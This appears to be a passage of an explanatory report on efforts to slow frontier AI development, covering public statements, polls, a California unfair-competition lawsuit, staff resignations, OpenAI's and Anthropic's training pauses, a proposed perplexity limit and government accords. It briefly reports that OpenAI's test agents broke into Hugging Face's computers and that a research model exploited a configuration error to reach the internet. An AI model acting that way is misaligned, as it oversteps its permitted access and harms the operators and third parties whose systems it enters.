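In October 2025 the same nonprofit published a shorter and more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Within five weeks, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released new leading models.

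On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after a record sale.

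Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. The statement can't have been the original reason for the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already told investors on 26 October that it was putting off the training by more than a month.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leading safety experts then wrote a letter calling for countries to coordinate the "pacing" of AI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI used the same word in August when it announced a pause in some of its training. The experts may have influenced how OpenAI described the pause, but the break-in is a more likely cause of the pause itself.

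Polls show much wider support for going slower. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose between safety and speed, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if companies then developed AI more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. A poll for the Future of Life Institute that autumn found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. Campaigners paid for the second poll, so Gallup's is better evidence, but Gallup asked about rules in general, not about a halt.

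People can support a rule in a poll without caring enough to vote for it. The Democrats won back control of Congress in November 2026 while calling for AI regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Voters had many other reasons to choose them, so the result doesn't show how much support a slowdown has.

### Asking a judge to halt development

On 12 November 2026, nine days after that election, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Petitioners had already failed to achieve such a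 halt.

The nonprofits rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. The name is misleading, because the section covers any unlawful or unfair business practice, whether or not it hurts a competitor. A plaintiff can use it to enforce another law that gives private citizens no right to sue. The nonprofits' argument has these steps:

1. By developing systems they can't control, the companies create a public nuisance, which means that they interfere with the health or property of the community at large.
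2. They also violate California's policies on safe frontier AI and on protecting computers from unauthorised access. The Hugging Face break-in is one of the main examples.
3. The companies are responsible for what their systems do. California law doesn't let a developer escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.
4. The danger will grow as the systems improve, so the court should stop the companies from improving them.

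The nonprofits must also show that they have been harmed themselves. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under Section 17200 only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in the case of a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing a policy of the insurer Aetna.

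The last step of the argument looks the hardest to establish. Judges usually order a company to end a particular nuisance, such as a factory's smoke, and the disaster that the nonprofits fear most hasn't happened. The companies' leaders have helped the nonprofits by describing that disaster in public. Amodei, for example, has put the chance of AI's future going very badly at one in four. But a judge would still have to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another and supervise five companies that disagree about how to measure capability. The order also wouldn't bind Chinese labs or any American company outside the case.

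By mid-November the suit had changed nothing for the companies or their users, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. State governments have brought similar cases. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded to the motion that it had already paused training its most capable models, but it had done so because of a security failure. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned.

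Courts have delayed a new technology before. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the University of California from spraying potato plants with bacteria that scientists had altered to protect crops from frost. The spraying would have been one of the first outdoor releases of genetically engineered organisms, and it didn't take place until 1987. The activist Jeremy Rifkin won the case because the government had not properly done the environmental review that federal law required, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. A law that required a safety review before each large training run would give AI's opponents similar grounds to sue.

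Lawsuits for damages have so far done less to slow the labs. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but it had raised $13 billion from investors that same week.

### Staff who object or leave

A few thousand researchers and engineers build the leading models, so they are harder to replace than customers. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google did not renew the contract. The Pentagon then gave the work to other companies, including Palantir.

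The most powerful staff revolt at a frontier lab aimed to keep the company's leader and continue its research, not to slow it down. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and they could continue the same research at Microsoft. Employees who want the research to slow down have no comparable place to go, and many own shares that gain value as the company grows.

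Individual resignations mostly matter through publicity. Jan Leike, who led an OpenAI team on controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products. Later that month he took his expertise to another lab, Anthropic. Many more people heard about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits the resignation with making safety concerns mainstream.

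OpenAI's leaders responded to this pressure, at least in words. Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs at a staff meeting in September 2026, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Resignations, former researchers' warnings and news of AI break-ins had come shortly before. More than 1,200 lab employees had signed July's petition, but nobody has yet organised a strike across several labs at once, which would test whether researchers could slow the field without their employers' consent.

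### How long the labs have paused

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a safety policy that committed it to pause training unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors moved ahead. The new policy still allowed for a delay if Anthropic believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

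OpenAI was the first of the two to stop a major kind of training for safety reasons that year. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October after an 11-day pause, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

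The two pauses add up to 25 days, but OpenAI didn't halt all its research during the first one. Other sources of delay are harder to measure. OpenAI moved engineers to security work and paused a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it watches. If every part of a lab's work needed 20% more compute, and its compute tripled each year, it would fall about two months behind. The permanent safeguards could therefore delay OpenAI more than the pauses did.

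The public hardly had to wait for OpenAI's next model, Astra, after the company said it would slow its development. OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra, and people were using it so heavily that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

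Anthropic's delay is longer. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

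A six-week delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A lab that works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops for six still makes 77% more progress than in a full year at the old speed.

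Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. If a lab finished a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers one model behind all year, while a 14-day wait would do so for only two weeks in every thirteen. The longer wait would directly slow the use of AI to build its successor. But it would be hard to enforce, because safety research is exempt and often uses the same methods as capabilities research.

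### Why each lab waits for the others

The labs are so close together that one can lose its lead by pausing briefly. Amodei says only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay halves a three-month lead. A lab that has fallen behind also has less influence over how others build AI.

That influence matters a great deal to Anthropic's leaders. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He thinks this works best when the company is ahead of its rivals, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also encouraging others to race towards superintelligence.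 He thinks spreading its safety practices doesn't justify this, because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate. If he is right about the practices, fear of losing influence is a poor reason for Anthropic to keep up with its rivals.

OpenAI's reason is more plainly commercial. Besides the cost of the September pause, its leaders complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would keep cautious labs from falling behind if reckless labs also agreed.

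Investors did not punish Anthropic for its caution. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking certain stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. It also doesn't prove that customers would stay with a lab that had fallen a year behind.

Labs could begin to coordinate before any law requires it. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting to reassure the public, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He added that "pacing" does not mean "stopping". By early November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both continued to release advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs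 Sam Altman*.

### A limit that everyone could measure

A shared limit needs a measurement that every lab accepts. OpenAI suggested basing it mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)]

Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. If a passage has two tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed between four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs could agree not to train a model below a certain value until they had better ways to monitor it.

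Perplexity is attractive because it tends to fall smoothly as pretraining gets larger, and a lab can calculate it without inventing a new test. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. For instance, a lab could make a model's probabilities less accurate without changing which token it ranks first, which would worsen its perplexity but leave many of its answers the same.

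Kaplan also warned that the limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or coding without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the limit could stop pretraining, use the same chips for reinforcement learning and keep making its models more capable. To prevent this, labs would have to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI proposes, and agree on how much weight to give each.

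The exchange is still some progress, because two companies that compete for the same customers published, or promised to publish, figures they would normally keep secret. But they have not agreed on a limit, a date or a penalty, so neither has to change its plans.

### What governments have agreed to

Many of the labs' proposals depend on governments, and the two most important governments were hostile at first. Alberto reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to keep China out of AI governance.

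Both governments softened their positions a little afterwards. That month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it relies mainly on the companies to regulate themselves.

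China's planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay suggests that officials are taking the danger more seriously, but it doesn't commit China to slow its labs. A hotline with the United States doesn't either, though it could help each country learn about the other's accidents. The two countries' clearest earlier agreement was also narrow. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

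Some wider measures are voluntary and others have the force of law:

| Measure | Legally binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Six American companies improve safety, mostly under their own supervision |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, November 2026 | No | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year |
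| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Yes | The largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| European Union's AI Act | Yes | Makers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks |
| American controls on chip exports | Yes | Companies need permission to sell advanced AI chips to China |

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call. It required little of them, with no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta still did not sign. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also asked for independent oversight in his appeal on 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, but he can't compel any country to provide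 it.

The binding safety laws don't cap what a model can do. Under California's law, a developer can keep training larger models if it publishes a plan and follows it. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but the company could still train and sell the model elsewhere. Informal pressure has had a more visible effect on one release. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from wide release during weeks of talks with American officials.

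A stricter American law has become more likely since the midterms, but Trump can veto it, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that crossed certain thresholds without better safeguards. It would apply to all American labs at once, so none would lose ground to another by complying. Chinese labs would still be free to catch up, which is why Amodei wants to keep the chip controls.

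Those controls, which began in October 2022, are the best evidence that a government can slow a lab that doesn't want to slow down. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the restrictions on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have responded by renting computing power abroad, using Chinese-made chips and finding ways to train models with less computation. Their best models have remained some months behind the American ones. But the controls were meant to preserve America's lead, and American labs kept building at full speed, so the controls have delayed AGI in China more than in the world as a whole.
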